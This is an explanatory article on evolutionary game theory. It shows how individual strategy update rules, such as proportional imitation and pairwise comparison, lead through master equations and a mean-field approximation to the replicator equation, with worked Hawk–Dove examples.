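# From strategy update rules to the replicator equation: master equations and the effect of the rule on evolutionary game outcomes

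## What are a strategy update rule and the replicator equation?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of games that large populations play repeatedly. Players inherit a strategy or pick one up from others, rather than working out the best move in advance. Strategies that earn more tend to become more common, which changes what other players earn. A strategy update rule is the rule by which an individual player keeps or changes her strategy when she has the chance to revise it. The replicator equation gives the speed at which each strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks. Many update rules are possible, but only some of them lead to the replicator equation.

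### The game and the population

A symmetric two-player game with two strategies is defined by a table of four payoffs. "Symmetric" means that both players have the same options and that a player's payoff depends only on what she and her opponent play. The usual example from biology is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals want the same resource. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down, and a Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the payoffs in terms of the resource's value V and the cost C of an injury. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the resource or be injured, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves share the resource and get V/2 each.

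Take V = 2 and C = 8, and add 4 to every payoff. That gives a running example with convenient numbers:

| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk earns | 1 | 6 |
| A Dove earns | 4 | 5 |

The extra 4 keeps all the payoffs positive, which matters for rules that treat a payoff as a number of offspring. It does not change any difference between Hawk and Dove payoffs.

Now put N of these animals into one population. Its configuration, n, is the list of how many play each strategy, and x_i = n_i/N is the share of strategy i. With only two strategies a single share is enough, so let x be the share of Hawks. The population is well-mixed: everyone is equally likely to meet (or copy) everyone else. A player therefore meets a Hawk with probability x and a Dove with probability 1 − x. (Strictly, nobody can meet herself, but in a large population the correction is negligible.) The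 expected payoffs are

u_H = 1·x + 6(1 − x) = 6 − 5x

u_D = 4x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − x

and the population average is ū = x·u_H + (1 − x)·u_D = 5 − 4x².

The difference u_H − u_D is 1 − 4x, so Hawks do better than Doves when they make up less than a quarter of the population and worse when they make up more. At a quarter, both earn 4.75. Everyone would earn 5 in a population of Doves, so the population need not move towards a higher average payoff.

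### The replicator equation

For any number of strategies, the replicator equation is

dx_i/dt = x_i(u_i − ū).

Divide both sides by x_i and the left side becomes the growth rate per user of the strategy, which equals the strategy's payoff advantage over the average. (Some texts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy among them, use the same name for a version divided by average fitness, the adjusted replicator equation.)

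With two strategies it simplifies. The average is ū = x·u_1 + (1 − x)·u_2, so u_1 − ū = (1 − x)(u_1 − u_2), and therefore

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u_1 − u_2).

The factor x(1 − x) is always positive when both strategies are present, so the sign of the payoff difference decides which way the population moves. Call the payoffs of strategy 1 against strategies 1 and 2 a and b, and those of strategy 2 against the same opponents c and d. Then u_1 − u_2 = (a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x), a straight line in x, and a straight line crosses zero at most once. As Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out, that leaves three possible outcomes, apart from the trivial case in which the payoffs are always equal:

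- Dominance: one strategy earns more at every mixture and takes over. The Prisoner's Dilemma is like this, with defection always ahead of cooperation.
- Coexistence: each strategy earns more when it is rare (b > d and c > a). The population settles at the mixture where the payoffs are equal, x = (b − d)/(b − d + c − a).
- Coordination, or bistability: each strategy earns more when it is common. The same formula now gives a tipping point, and the starting mixture decides which strategy wins. If two players earn 1 for matching on strategy 1, 2 for matching on strategy 2 and nothing otherwise, strategy 1 wins only from a starting share above two thirds.

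Hawk–Dove is a coexistence game. The equation for the running example is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 4x). It predicts no change at its three rest points, x = 0, x = 1/4 and x = 1. One of the strategies is missing at x = 0 and x = 1. At 10 per cent Hawks, their share rises at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054 per unit of time, and it takes about 2.1 units to reach 20 per cent. At 90 per cent, it falls at 0.234 per unit of time.

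The state x = 0.1 is convenient for comparing rules. Sandholm (2015) notes in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* that in a two-strategy game, all rules that increase the share of the strategy with the higher payoff move the shares in the same direction. With three strategies, the direction can also depend on the rule. For Hawks and Doves, we therefore mainly compare speed. This requires the same time scale for every rule, so in the running example each player gets, on average, one chance to revise their strategy per unit of time.

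### The rules, and whether they can bring a strategy back

Formally, an update rule is a set of individual transition rates. The rate w(i→j) is the probability per unit time that a player of strategy i switches to j, given the current state of the population. Economists tend to call the same object a revision protocol. Six rules matter most in what follows:

- Proportional imitation: copy a randomly met player who earns more, with probability proportional to the payoff difference.
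- Linear pairwise comparison (some papers call it the local update): copy a randomly met player with probability one half plus a term proportional to the payoff difference, which means sometimes copying a player who earns less.
- The Fermi rule: copy a randomly met player with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)), where Δ is that player's payoff minus one's own and K is the noise.
- The Moran process: one individual reproduces with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random individual.
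- Imitate if better: copy a randomly met player whenever that player earns more, however small the difference.
- Imitate the best: copy the highest earner among all the players observed.

In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth treat the Moran process as a kind of imitation, even though no player in it decides anything, because the net effect of a birth and a death is that a copy of one player's strategy replaces another's.

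All six rules are imitative, meaning that a player can only adopt a strategy somebody is already using, so a strategy that dies out stays extinct. Innovative rules also let players adopt unused strategies. Proportional imitation, for example, differs from the innovative rule behind the Smith dynamic only in how a player finds a candidate strategy. Under proportional imitation, she considers the strategy of someone she meets, so she considers strategy j with probability x_j. Under the Smith rule, she picks a candidate from all possible strategies with equal probability. Under both rules, she then adopts the candidate with a probability proportional to its payoff advantage, if it has one.

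In a population of only Doves, each Dove earns 5, but a lone Hawk would earn 6. Under the Smith rule, some Doves soon try Hawk and the population moves toward the mixture. Under proportional imitation, the population never changes because there is no Hawk to copy. The replicator equation therefore has a rest point at x = 0, even though any Dove could gain by switching, which means the state is not a Nash equilibrium. Sandholm reports that rest points that are not Nash equilibria cannot be stable, and that no population starting with every strategy present converges to one.

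The two kinds of rule can also lead to different outcomes when every strategy is already in use. In the standard Rock-Paper-Scissors game, the shares move in closed loops under the replicator equation but converge to one third each under the Smith dynamic. The rules can also differ in how they treat strictly dominated strategies, which earn less than some other strategy whatever the state of the population. The textbook result is that imitative dynamics always eliminate these strategies, while innovative dynamics may not. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, argue that imitation itself does not explain this difference. Innovative rules favour rare strategies, because a player can choose a strategy however few people use it, and that advantage can outweigh a somewhat lower payoff. Imitation has no such bias if the player meets one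 other person at random and then decides whether to copy. If she looks at several people before choosing whom to copy, the rule can favour rare or common strategies, and dominated strategies can survive. Knowing that a rule is imitative therefore tells us less than the older literature suggests, and how a player chooses whom to look at deserves as much attention as how she compares payoffs.

### What the models take for granted

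Unless stated otherwise, four assumptions hold throughout.

Players update one at a time. Sandholm pictures each player with an alarm clock that rings at random moments, independently of everyone else's. When it rings, the player can change strategy or keep the current one. Two clocks never ring at the same instant, so each event changes the share of Hawks by at most 1/N. This assumption affects the dynamics. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) proves that if the population instead moves in large enough discrete steps, any two-strategy game of the Hawk–Dove type can behave chaotically under some update rules, both imitative and innovative.

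Players respond only to the present state, without remembering the past or looking ahead. Together with the random clocks, this makes the population's configuration a Markov process, which is a random process where the chances of what comes next depend on the current state and not on how it was reached. For example, if 10 of 100 players are Hawks, the next revision leaves 9, 10 or 11 Hawks, and the probability of each is the same whether the number of Hawks has been rising or falling.

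Everyone uses the same update rule. Players differ in their strategies, Hawk or Dove, but not in how they revise them.

Finally, players compare payoffs averaged over many games. Szabó and Fáth assume that players revise their strategies much less often than they play, so each player's average payoff is close to the expected payoff u_i. Otherwise, chance could distort the comparison. At x = 0.1, Hawks average 5.5 and Doves 4.9, but a Hawk whose last opponent was another Hawk earned only 1 in that game and, judging by that game alone, would want to become a Dove.

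These assumptions are not very realistic for people, who remember things and differ from one another. They are used because they make it possible to calculate the effect of a rule on its own.

### An equation without a behaviour

Evolutionary game theory began without an equation for how strategies spread over time. In *The logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. They treated payoffs as contributions to reproductive success. In this approach, as Maynard Smith (1989) later wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, "natural selection replaces reason". Maynard Smith and Price looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly one that no rare mutant can beat once most of the population uses it.

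They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, including a "Hawk" and a peaceful "Mouse", the forerunner of the Dove. Against a Hawk, a Mouse averaged 19.5 and another Hawk averaged −19.5. Against a Mouse, a Hawk averaged 80 and another Mouse averaged 29. Each strategy did better than the other when it was rare, which is the coexistence pattern again. With only those two strategies present, the replicator equation would put the balance at about 57 per cent Hawks. But a stability test of this kind applies to a population already at some state and doesn't describe how the population moves from one state to another.

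*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) derives the replicator equation from population growth. It assumes that every individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. If the number n_i of i-players grows at rate r_i, then dn_i/dt = r_i·n_i, and the whole population N grows at the average rate r̄. Differentiating the share x_i = n_i/N gives dx_i/dt = x_i(r_i − r̄). This is the replicator equation when the growth rate r_i is taken to be the payoff u_i. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund gave the equation its name in 1983.

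Individuals in that derivation never change strategy. Taylor and Jonker did mention that individuals might "switch to strategies that are doing well", but they modelled only births and deaths. Later authors often left out individuals altogether. Hofbauer and Sigmund, for example, postulate that a strategy's growth rate per user equals its payoff minus the average payoff. Mertikopoulos and Viossat stress that the interpretation in terms of imitation came afterwards. By then social scientists had good reason to want one, because the people in their models change strategies rather than reproduce, and the population size is fixed.

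To find out which individual behaviour, if any, the replicator equation describes, researchers now usually start with the rates at which individuals switch strategies and derive how the population changes. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) takes this approach. Assuming the equation first and then looking for a behaviour that fits it would not answer the question.

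## How do individual switching rates become one equation for the population?

An update rule describes one player, while the replicator equation describes the share of a population using each strategy. The usual derivation of the equation from the rule comes from statistical physics, through a series of papers by the physicist Dirk Helbing in the 1990s. It uses the individual switching rates to write an equation for the probability of every configuration of the population. From that equation it derives another for the average number of players using each strategy, and then makes one approximation.

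An artificial rule that ignores payoffs keeps the arithmetic short. A population of 100 players has 10 Hawks and 90 Doves. A Dove who meets a Hawk becomes a Hawk with probability 0.5, and a Hawk who meets a Dove becomes a Dove with probability 0.3.

### From one player to the whole population

The derivation starts from the individual transition rate, now written w(i→j; n) because it usually depends on the configuration n. The configuration affects whom a player is likely to meet and, under most rules, each strategy's payoff.

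For a copying rule, the rate is the number of chances to revise per unit of time, times the probability of meeting a j-player, times the probability of copying her. With one chance per unit of time and 10 Hawks among 100 players,

w(D→H) = 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

w(H→D) = 1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

A single Hawk is more likely to switch than a single Dove, even though each meeting favours Hawks, because Hawks meet so many Doves.

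All the i-players have the same rate and they switch independently of one another, so their rates add up. The population therefore moves from configuration n to the configuration n′ with one i-player fewer and one j-player more at the rate

W(n→n′) = n_i · w(i→j; n).

W is zero between configurations that differ by more than one player's switch, because two players never revise at the same instant. In the example, 90 Doves switch at rate 0.05 each and 10 Hawks at rate 0.27 each, so the population moves to 11 Hawks at rate 4.5 and to 9 Hawks at rate 2.7. Players get roughly 100 chances to revise in a unit of time, and about 93 of these lead to no switch.

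### The master equation

Because the switches are random, we can only give the probability P(n, t) that the population is in configuration n at time t. If thousands of separate populations start in the same configuration and follow the same rule, P(n, t) is approximately the fraction of them in configuration n at time t. P(n, t) changes smoothly, even though each population jumps between configurations at random.

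Helbing, in *A stochastic behavioral model and a 'microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory*, first writes the master equation in words: the probability of n changes by "inflow into n − outflow from n". In symbols,

dP(n, t)/dt = Σ_n′ [P(n′, t)·W(n′→n) − P(n, t)·W(n→n′)].

The inflow from n′ is the fraction of populations now in n′ times the rate at which each of them moves to n. The outflow works the same way in the other direction. For the configuration with 10 Hawks, the equation is

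dP(10)/dt = 4.095·P(9) + 2.937·P(11) − 7.2·P(10).

Here 4.095 is the rate at which a population with 9 Hawks gains one (91 × 0.09 × 0.5), and 2.937 is the rate at which a population with 11 Hawks loses one (11 × 0.89 × 0.3). If every population starts with exactly 10 Hawks, P(10) starts at 1 and initially falls at rate 7.2, while P(11) rises at rate 4.5 and P(9) at rate 2.7. The probabilities always sum to 1 because any probability lost by one configuration is gained by another.

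Everything so far is exact, but there is one such equation for every configuration. A hundred players have 101 possible configurations with two strategies, 5,151 with three and about 4.6 million with five. Helbing's *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* gives this as the reason for looking for something simpler than a numerical solution.

### The exact equation for the average

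Usually we only want to know how many players use each strategy on average. That average is

⟨n_i⟩ = Σ_n n_i·P(n, t),

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all the imagined populations. To find how it changes, multiply the master equation by n_i and sum over all configurations:

d⟨n_i⟩/dt = Σ_n Σ_n′ n_i·[P(n′, t)·W(n′→n) − P(n, t)·W(n→n′)].

Every possible jump appears twice in this double sum. It appears as an arrival, multiplied by the number of i-players after the jump, and as a departure, multiplied by the number before it. If we swap the names n and n′ in the arrivals, we can put the two entries together:

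d⟨n_i⟩/dt = Σ_n Σ_n′ (n′_i − n_i)·W(n→n′)·P(n, t).

The difference n′_i − n_i is +1 when a player adopts strategy i, −1 when a player gives it up and 0 when a player switches between two other strategies. Inserting the rates W then leaves

d⟨n_i⟩/dt = Σ_j ⟨n_j·w(j→i; n) − n_i·w(i→j; n)⟩.

The average number of i-players grows at the average rate at which players adopt i minus the average rate at which they abandon it. This is still exact for a population of any size. When all the populations have 10 Hawks, the average number of Hawks rises at 4.5 − 2.7 = 1.8 per unit of time.

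### Closing the equation

Unfortunately, the exact equation is hard to use. To average n_j·w(j→i; n) over all the populations, we need to know the probability of every configuration, which means solving the master equation after all. The way out is to replace the average of the rates by the rates at the average configuration:

⟨n_i·w(i→j; n)⟩ ≈ ⟨n_i⟩·w(i→j; ⟨n⟩).

This "closes" the equation, meaning that the only unknowns left are the averages we want to calculate. The approximation is good when nearly all the imagined populations are in nearly the same state. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation, and *Redefining Fitness* (2025) describes the replicator equation in those terms, as an infinite-population, time-averaged limit.

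Now divide by N and write x_i for the average share ⟨n_i⟩/N:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j [x_j·w(j→i) − x_i·w(i→j)].

This is the mean value equation. The population size does not appear in it, provided the rates depend only on the shares. In the example, the share of Hawks rises at 0.018 per unit of time, which is 1.8 Hawks divided by 100 players. We get the equation for a particular rule by inserting its rates for w. For instance, proportional imitation gives the replicator equation.

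### Two strategies

With two strategies, the number of players using strategy 1 can only go up by one, go down by one or stay the same. Papers on finite populations usually divide time into small steps, with at most one change in each. In *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012), for example, T⁺ is the probability that the number rises in a given step, T⁻ is the probability that it falls, and 1 − T⁺ − T⁻ is the probability that nothing changes. If one randomly chosen player revises in each step, then

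T⁺ = (1 − x)·w(2→1) and T⁻ = x·w(1→2).

To raise the number, the chosen player must be using strategy 2 and must then switch. With N players who each revise once per unit of time, a unit contains N steps. Each switch changes the share by 1/N, so the two factors cancel and the mean value equation becomes

dx/dt = T⁺ − T⁻.

With 10 per cent Hawks, T⁺ = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and T⁻ = 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027. The difference is 0.018 again.

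Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, arrive at the same formula by letting the population grow. They write the two-strategy master equation in steps, measure time in units of N steps and expand for large N. The random part of the motion shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, leaving T⁺ − T⁻. This derivation shows why a large population makes the approximation reasonable, whereas the closing step assumes that the populations stay close together.

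For more than two strategies, *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* (2012) gives each ordered pair of strategies a probability T_kj that a j-player replaces a k-player. The share of strategy j then changes at rate Σ_k (T_kj − T_jk). Some processes do not fit this scheme. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes one of them, the Wright–Fisher process, in which a new generation replaces the whole population at once. The share can then jump any distance in a single step, so the probabilities of going up or down by one are not enough to describe it.

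### What the approximation discards

Under the artificial rule, T⁺ − T⁻ = 0.2·x(1 − x). Let m be the average share of Hawks over all the imagined populations and σ² the variance of that share, a measure of how far apart the populations are. The exact equation contains the average of x(1 − x), while the closed equation contains m(1 − m). Since the average of x² is m² + σ²,

⟨x(1 − x)⟩ = m(1 − m) − σ².

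The closed equation leaves out the variance. Suppose half the populations have 30 per cent Hawks and the other half 70 per cent. The average share is 0.5 and the variance is 0.04. In every population x(1 − x) is 0.21, but the closed equation uses 0.25, the value for a population with 50 per cent Hawks. It therefore gives a speed of 0.05 instead of 0.042, which is 19 per cent too fast.

The same thing happens when payoffs matter. In the Hawk–Dove example with the replicator equation, the share of Hawks, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)(1 − 4x). If half the populations have 5 per cent Hawks and half have 15 per cent, the rates are 0.038 and 0.051. Their average is 0.0445, but the closed equation, evaluated at the average share of 10 per cent, gives 0.054.

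The variance depends on the population size. When all the populations start in the same configuration, the variance starts at zero and initially grows by (T⁺ + T⁻)/N per unit of time. For the artificial rule at 10 per cent Hawks, this rate is 0.00072 with 100 players and 0.0000072 with 10,000.

For some rules, the approximation introduces no error. Suppose players switch spontaneously at constant rates, as in the simplest models of mutation. Each Hawk becomes a Dove at rate 0.1, and each Dove becomes a Hawk at rate 0.02, so the flows are 0.1·n_H and 0.02·n_D. The average of a number times a constant is the constant times the average, so the closed equation dx/dt = 0.02(1 − x) − 0.1x is exact for the average, even in a population of ten.

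Interactions between individuals can prevent the equation for the averages from closing. *Interrelations between Stochastic Equations for Systems with Pair Interactions* (Helbing, 1991) shows that if individuals influence each other in pairs, this equation contains averages of products such as ⟨n_i·n_j⟩. The equation for those averages contains averages of products of three numbers, and so on without end. Helbing's later statement that the mean value equations are exact only if the individual rates do not depend on the configuration is slightly too strict. If players copied whomever they met with the same probability regardless of strategy, the rates would depend on the configuration, but the flows between any two strategies would always cancel, so the average would stay constant, as the closed equation predicts.

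Helbing's remedy is to keep the variance in the calculation. With f(x) = T⁺ − T⁻, the corrected equation for two strategies is

dm/dt ≈ f(m) + ½·σ²·f″(m),

where f″ is the second derivative, a measure of how sharply f curves. For the populations at 30 and 70 per cent this gives 0.05 − 0.008 = 0.042, the exact speed. The catch is that we also need to know how the variance changes, and the equation for that is itself approximate.

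Helbing uses the relative variance, σ²/m², to judge when the equations are reliable. In his numerical work, the closed equation began to deviate from the exact average once the relative variance exceeded 0.04, and the corrected equations remained reliable up to about 0.12. These figures come from a few worked cases, so they are better read as rules of thumb than as general limits. The populations at 30 and 70 per cent have a relative variance of 0.16, which is too high for either the closed equation or the corrected ones.

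### When the average describes nobody

The approximation can fail badly when populations that start alike end up in different states. In Helbing's example, two streams of pedestrians meet head-on. Two people pass smoothly if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they have to stop. Neither side is better in itself, but each works better the more people use it. The pedestrians imitate each other in a way that gives the replicator equation, and also switch sides spontaneously at a constant rate W.

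Let A be the extra payoff from choosing the same side as the other person, and set the rate of meetings to 1. The closed equation for the share x who keep right is

dx/dt = (2x − 1)·[A·x(1 − x) − W].

If W is larger than A/4, spontaneous switching prevents any convention from forming and the population settles at an even split. If W is smaller, the even split becomes unstable and two stable rest points appear. With A = 1 and W = 0.09, they are at 10 and 90 per cent.

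Under the closed equation, a convention that starts with a 60 per cent share grows to 90 per cent. But in a small population, a run of chance switches can carry the majority over to the other convention, so some of the imagined populations end up near 10 per cent and the average stays below 90. In the long run, both conventions are equally likely to hold the majority, so the average goes to 50 per cent, even though hardly any of the populations has that share. Helbing calculated the full probability distribution for 40 individuals and found a single peak when spontaneous switching is frequent, a very broad distribution at the critical rate and two separate peaks below it.

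Helbing argues that in such a case the closed equation still gives the most probable course of events in a large population, even though it no longer gives the average. The most probable course is more useful for something that happens once, such as a country settling on which side of the road to drive on, while the average is more useful for something that happens repeatedly in many similar groups.

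### How the method reached game theory

Physicists and chemists had long used master equations for gases, chemical reactions and lasers. From the early 1970s Weidlich, later with Haag, applied the same mathematics to opinion formation, migration and the growth of settlements. Helbing, who worked at an institute for theoretical physics in Stuttgart, adopted the method from them. His 1991 paper is about "systems" that interact in pairs, not about games, and its example is a chemical reaction in which two particles bind together.

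Later papers treat the systems as people. Helbing's *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions* distinguishes three possible outcomes when two people meet. One may imitate the other, change behaviour to avoid doing the same as the other (the "snob effect"), or move to a third behaviour as a compromise. The replicator equation is a special case with no avoidance or compromise, in which people imitate only those who do better. In a simulation of the wider model where avoidance was the only process, the most popular behaviour could not take over, and the other behaviours kept some of their users.

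Helbing, in *Stochastic and Boltzmann-like models for behavioral changes*, calls the resulting equations "Boltzmann-like" because they resemble Boltzmann's equation for colliding gas molecules. Physicists derive that equation by assuming "molecular chaos", which means that two molecules about to collide are statistically independent. In a game, the closing step relies on the corresponding assumption that one player's strategy gives no information about the strategy of the player she meets, beyond what the overall shares give. That is plausible in a well-mixed population but much less so where people keep meeting the same neighbours.

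Helbing wanted to find a behaviour that would explain the replicator equation, and his papers concentrate on imitation. In their 2007 review, Szabó and Fáth apply the same derivation to a range of rules, including innovative ones in which players work out a best reply. They write down the individual rates for each rule and treat the mean value equation as a general method for turning those rates into population dynamics.

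### Players with a memory

The master equation used here relies on the Markov assumption that switching rates do not depend on the population's past. This excludes much ordinary behaviour, such as judging a strategy by how it did last month, being reluctant to switch again after a recent switch, or extrapolating a trend. Rates may still vary with the date, for example because payoffs are higher in summer.

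The assumption also restricts when players revise. With a randomly ringing clock, the time since the last ring has no effect on when the next one comes. If instead every player revised exactly once a year, someone who revised yesterday would not do so today, but the configuration doesn't record when anyone last revised. Splitting the strategies can sometimes fix this, for example by counting "Hawks who switched recently" separately from other Hawks. This works well only if there are few such details to track.

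Generalised master equations drop the assumption altogether. In these, the change in probability now depends on the state of the population at all earlier times, weighted by a function called a memory kernel. Helbing gives the corresponding mean value equation:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j ∫ [x_j(t′)·w_{t−t′}(j→i) − x_i(t′)·w_{t−t′}(i→j)] dt′,

where the integral runs over all past times t′ up to the present t, and the rates depend on the shares at t′ as well as on how long ago that was. If memory fades exponentially, each rate is the ordinary rate multiplied by (1/τ)·exp(−(t − t′)/τ), where τ is the typical length of memory. As τ approaches zero, only the present counts and the ordinary mean value equation returns.

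*Non-Markovian Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (2024) studies a case in which memory comes only from the timing of reactions. The waiting times for one of the reactions that change the population follow a power-law or gamma distribution instead of the exponential distribution of a memoryless process. For the power law, the master equation is, to leading order, that of the memoryless game with an extra factor that depends on the current configuration. An equation without explicit memory can therefore still describe the game in this case, but its rates differ from those of a memoryless rule.

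## Which imitation rules give exactly the replicator equation?

The best-known rule that leads to the replicator equation is proportional imitation, in which players copy only those who earn more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) calls it the archetypal revision protocol and credits it to a 1992 paper by Helbing. Several other imitation rules give the same equation, including some in which players often copy people who earn less.

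### From the rule to the equation

A player of strategy i meets a j-player with probability x_j, so under proportional imitation she switches to j at the rate

w(i→j) = x_j·max(u_j − u_i, 0),

where max(a, 0) is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Inserting this into the mean value equation gives

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_i·x_j·[max(u_i − u_j, 0) − max(u_j − u_i, 0)].

The first term in the bracket comes from j-players who adopt i, and the second from i-players who adopt j. At most one of them is above zero. For any number a, max(a, 0) − max(−a, 0) = a: if a is 3 we get 3 − 0, and if a is −3 we get 0 − 3. The bracket is therefore just u_i − u_j, and

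dx_i/dt = x_i·Σ_j x_j(u_i − u_j) = x_i(u_i − ū),

because the shares x_j add up to 1 and the sum of x_j·u_j is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation, for any number of strategies.

In the Hawk–Dove example with 10 per cent Hawks, a Hawk earns 5.5 and a Dove 4.9. A Dove meets a Hawk with probability 0.1 and then copies it with probability 0.6, the difference between their payoffs. Hawks never copy Doves. The share of Hawks therefore rises at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054, which matches the replicator equation.

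The equation compares each strategy's payoff with the population average, but players don't need to know that average, because the comparison comes from adding up many comparisons between two players. Suppose three strategies earn 1, 2 and 4 and have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the average payoff is 1.9. The middle strategy gains 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15 from players of the worst one and loses 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.12 to the best one. Its share therefore grows at a rate of 0.03, which equals 0.3 × (2 − 1.9).

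A probability cannot exceed 1, but the payoff difference between Hawks and Doves does once Hawks make up more than half the population. Modellers therefore multiply the difference by a constant k, small enough to keep the probability from exceeding 1. This makes the population change k times as fast but leaves the rest points and paths the same, so "exactly the replicator equation" always means up to such a constant. At 10 per cent Hawks, k = 1 works, so 0.054 remains the figure for comparing rules there.

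### Other ways of copying

Under linear pairwise comparison, the rule that Traulsen and colleagues proposed in 2005, a player copies the person she meets with probability

1/2 + (s/2)·(u_j − u_i)/D,

where s is the selection intensity and D is the largest possible payoff difference. They wanted a rule that uses only local information, and here a player needs only her own payoff, one other person's and the constant D. The one half appears in both directions and cancels, leaving the replicator equation with k = s/D.

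Helbing gives a whole family of such rules. In it, an i-player who meets a j-player copies her at the rate

C + λ·u_j − (1 − λ)·u_i.

The switching rate depends only on the other person's success when λ = 1 and only on the player's own dissatisfaction when λ = 0, in which case she copies whomever she meets more readily the less she earns herself. Values in between mix the two, and λ = 1/2 is linear pairwise comparison. Subtracting the rate for the opposite switch removes C and leaves u_j − u_i for every λ. Helbing warns that C must be large enough to prevent negative rates, which are meaningless. With λ = 0 and C = 5, for instance, a Hawk earning 5.5 would switch at a rate of −0.5.

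The next table shows four rules applied to the population with 10 per cent Hawks. The game's payoffs run from 1 to 6, so D = 5. Each rule uses the largest constant that keeps its probabilities between 0 and 1 for all payoffs in that range.

| Rule | Dove copies a Hawk she meets | Hawk copies a Dove she meets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Linear pairwise comparison, s = 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
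| Other person's success only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Own dissatisfaction only | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The share of Hawks rises at 0.09 × 0.12 = 0.0108 under all four rules, a fifth of 0.054, but the amount of switching differs greatly. In a population of 1,000 under proportional imitation, about 11 Doves become Hawks per unit of time and no Hawks become Doves. If only the other person's success matters, 81 Doves become Hawks and 70 Hawks become Doves. The extra switches cancel on average, but they add noise in a finite population.

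### The condition these rules share

An imitation rule gives exactly the replicator equation if the probability that an i-player copies j, minus the probability that a j-player copies i, equals k(u_j − u_i), with the same k for every pair of strategies and every state of the population. If the probabilities depend only on the two payoffs, this condition is also necessary. In a population with only strategies i and j, x_j changes at a rate of x_i·x_j times the difference in probabilities, which can match the replicator equation only if that difference is proportional to the payoff gap.

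A constant that varies between pairs of strategies can even reverse the direction a strategy's share moves. Suppose again that three strategies earn 1, 2 and 4, but players now switch between the two better ones at twice the rate that the payoff gap alone would give. The middle strategy still gains 0.15 but now loses 0.24, so its share shrinks even though it earns more than the average.

The condition also assumes that players meet at random, which gives the factor x_j. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) reports a result from Mertikopoulos and Viossat that if copying favours common strategies instead, a strictly dominated strategy can take over the population if it starts as the majority, provided it earns only slightly less than the strategy that dominates it.

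### Why copy in proportion to the difference?

Proportional imitation gives the replicator equation. The economist Karl Schlag tried to show that a sensible person with very little information would choose this rule.

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996), members of a population repeatedly choose from a fixed set of actions. Each action yields a random payoff from its own distribution. They know the lowest and highest possible payoffs but not the distributions. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. After each round, everyone sees one other person's action and payoff, then chooses again, remembering only that round. Any two people are equally likely to observe each other.

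A newcomer must pick one rule for all bandits of this kind. She then replaces a randomly chosen member of the population and takes over that person's action. Schlag calls a rule improving if her expected payoff, averaged over the positions she might have entered, never falls from one round to the next. This must hold for any payoff distributions and any behavior by the others. Never switching is trivially improving, so the question is which improving rules sometimes raise her expected payoff.

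An improving rule must be imitative, because an action the person has not seen might be the worst one available. It must also satisfy the linearity condition for the payoffs people receive. If one person earned y and the other earned z, the probability that the first copies the second minus the probability that the second copies the first must equal k(z − y), where k may depend on the pair of actions.

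An example shows why only a linear rule works. Suppose payoffs lie between 1 and 6. A safe action always pays 3, and a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4, so both average 3. If the bad outcome were slightly less likely, the risky action would be better and people would have to switch to it more often than away from it, and if it were slightly more likely, they would have to do the reverse. At 0.6 the two flows must therefore balance. The net tendency to switch from a payoff of 3 to one of 6 applies 40 per cent of the time, and the net tendency to switch from 1 to 3 applies 60 per cent of the time, so the first must be one and a half times as strong as the second. This is also the ratio of the payoff differences, 3 and 2. Repeating the argument for other payoffs shows that the net tendency to switch must be proportional to the payoff difference.

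Imitate if better fails this test because it ignores the size of the payoff difference. Suppose the safe action has a payoff of 2 instead of 3, so that the risky action, with an average payoff of 3, is better. A safe player who observes a risky one sees a higher payoff only 40 per cent of the time, while a risky player who observes a safe one does so 60 per cent of the time. More players therefore switch to the worse action than away from it, and in a large population almost everyone eventually uses it. Under proportional imitation with k = 1/5, the safe player switches with probability 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 and the risky player with probability 0.6 × 1/5 = 0.12, so the net movement is towards the better action.

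Many rules are improving, so Schlag looks for the best of them. The expected gain from switching between two actions is proportional to k times the square of the difference in their average payoffs. The best rules therefore have the largest possible k, which is 1 divided by the range of payoffs. All four rules in the table reach that maximum, and no improving rule has a higher expected gain in any bandit. Proportional imitation is better than the other best rules only on secondary criteria. It is the only one under which players never copy someone who earned less, and it has the least switching and the least random variation in the next round's average payoff.

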